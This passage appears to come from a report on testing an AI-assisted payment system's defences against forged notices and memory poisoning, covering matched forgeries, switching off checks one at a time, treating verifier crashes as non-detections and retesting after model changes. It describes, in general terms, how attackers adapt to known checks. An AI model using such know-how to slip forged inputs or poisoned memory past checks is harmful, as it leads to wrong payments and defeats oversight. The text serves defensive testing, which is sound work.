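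Each forged notice should have a genuine counterpart with the same layout and length. Otherwise a detector might learn to recognise the company's test forgeries by their formatting. Someone who didn't write the rules should prepare the forgeries and keep at least one type secret until the final test. For attacks on memory, the testers can draw on existing collections, such as the 1,227 hand-checked cases in *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026). Attackers who know how a check works usually adapt to it, so its detection rate against them tends to be lower than the published one.

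The testers should then switch off one check at a time and rerun the forged cases. If the number of wrong payments stays the same without the reviewer, the reviewer adds little to the other checks. The testers should also record which forgeries each check misses, to see how much the misses overlap.

A crash must not count as a detection. Liu and Yu stopped the experiment when the verifier failed unexpectedly, instead of recording a rejection. A program that rejects everything would pass any test made up only of altered records, so they also gave the verifier 1,000 valid chains, all of which it accepted.

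The report should give counts as well as percentages, and list the model versions, prompts, policies and random seeds. Liu and Yu set aside some of their own older results because such details were missing. After any change to a model, a prompt or the memory software, the company should at least retest the forged notices that once got through and test a new sample of clean cases.
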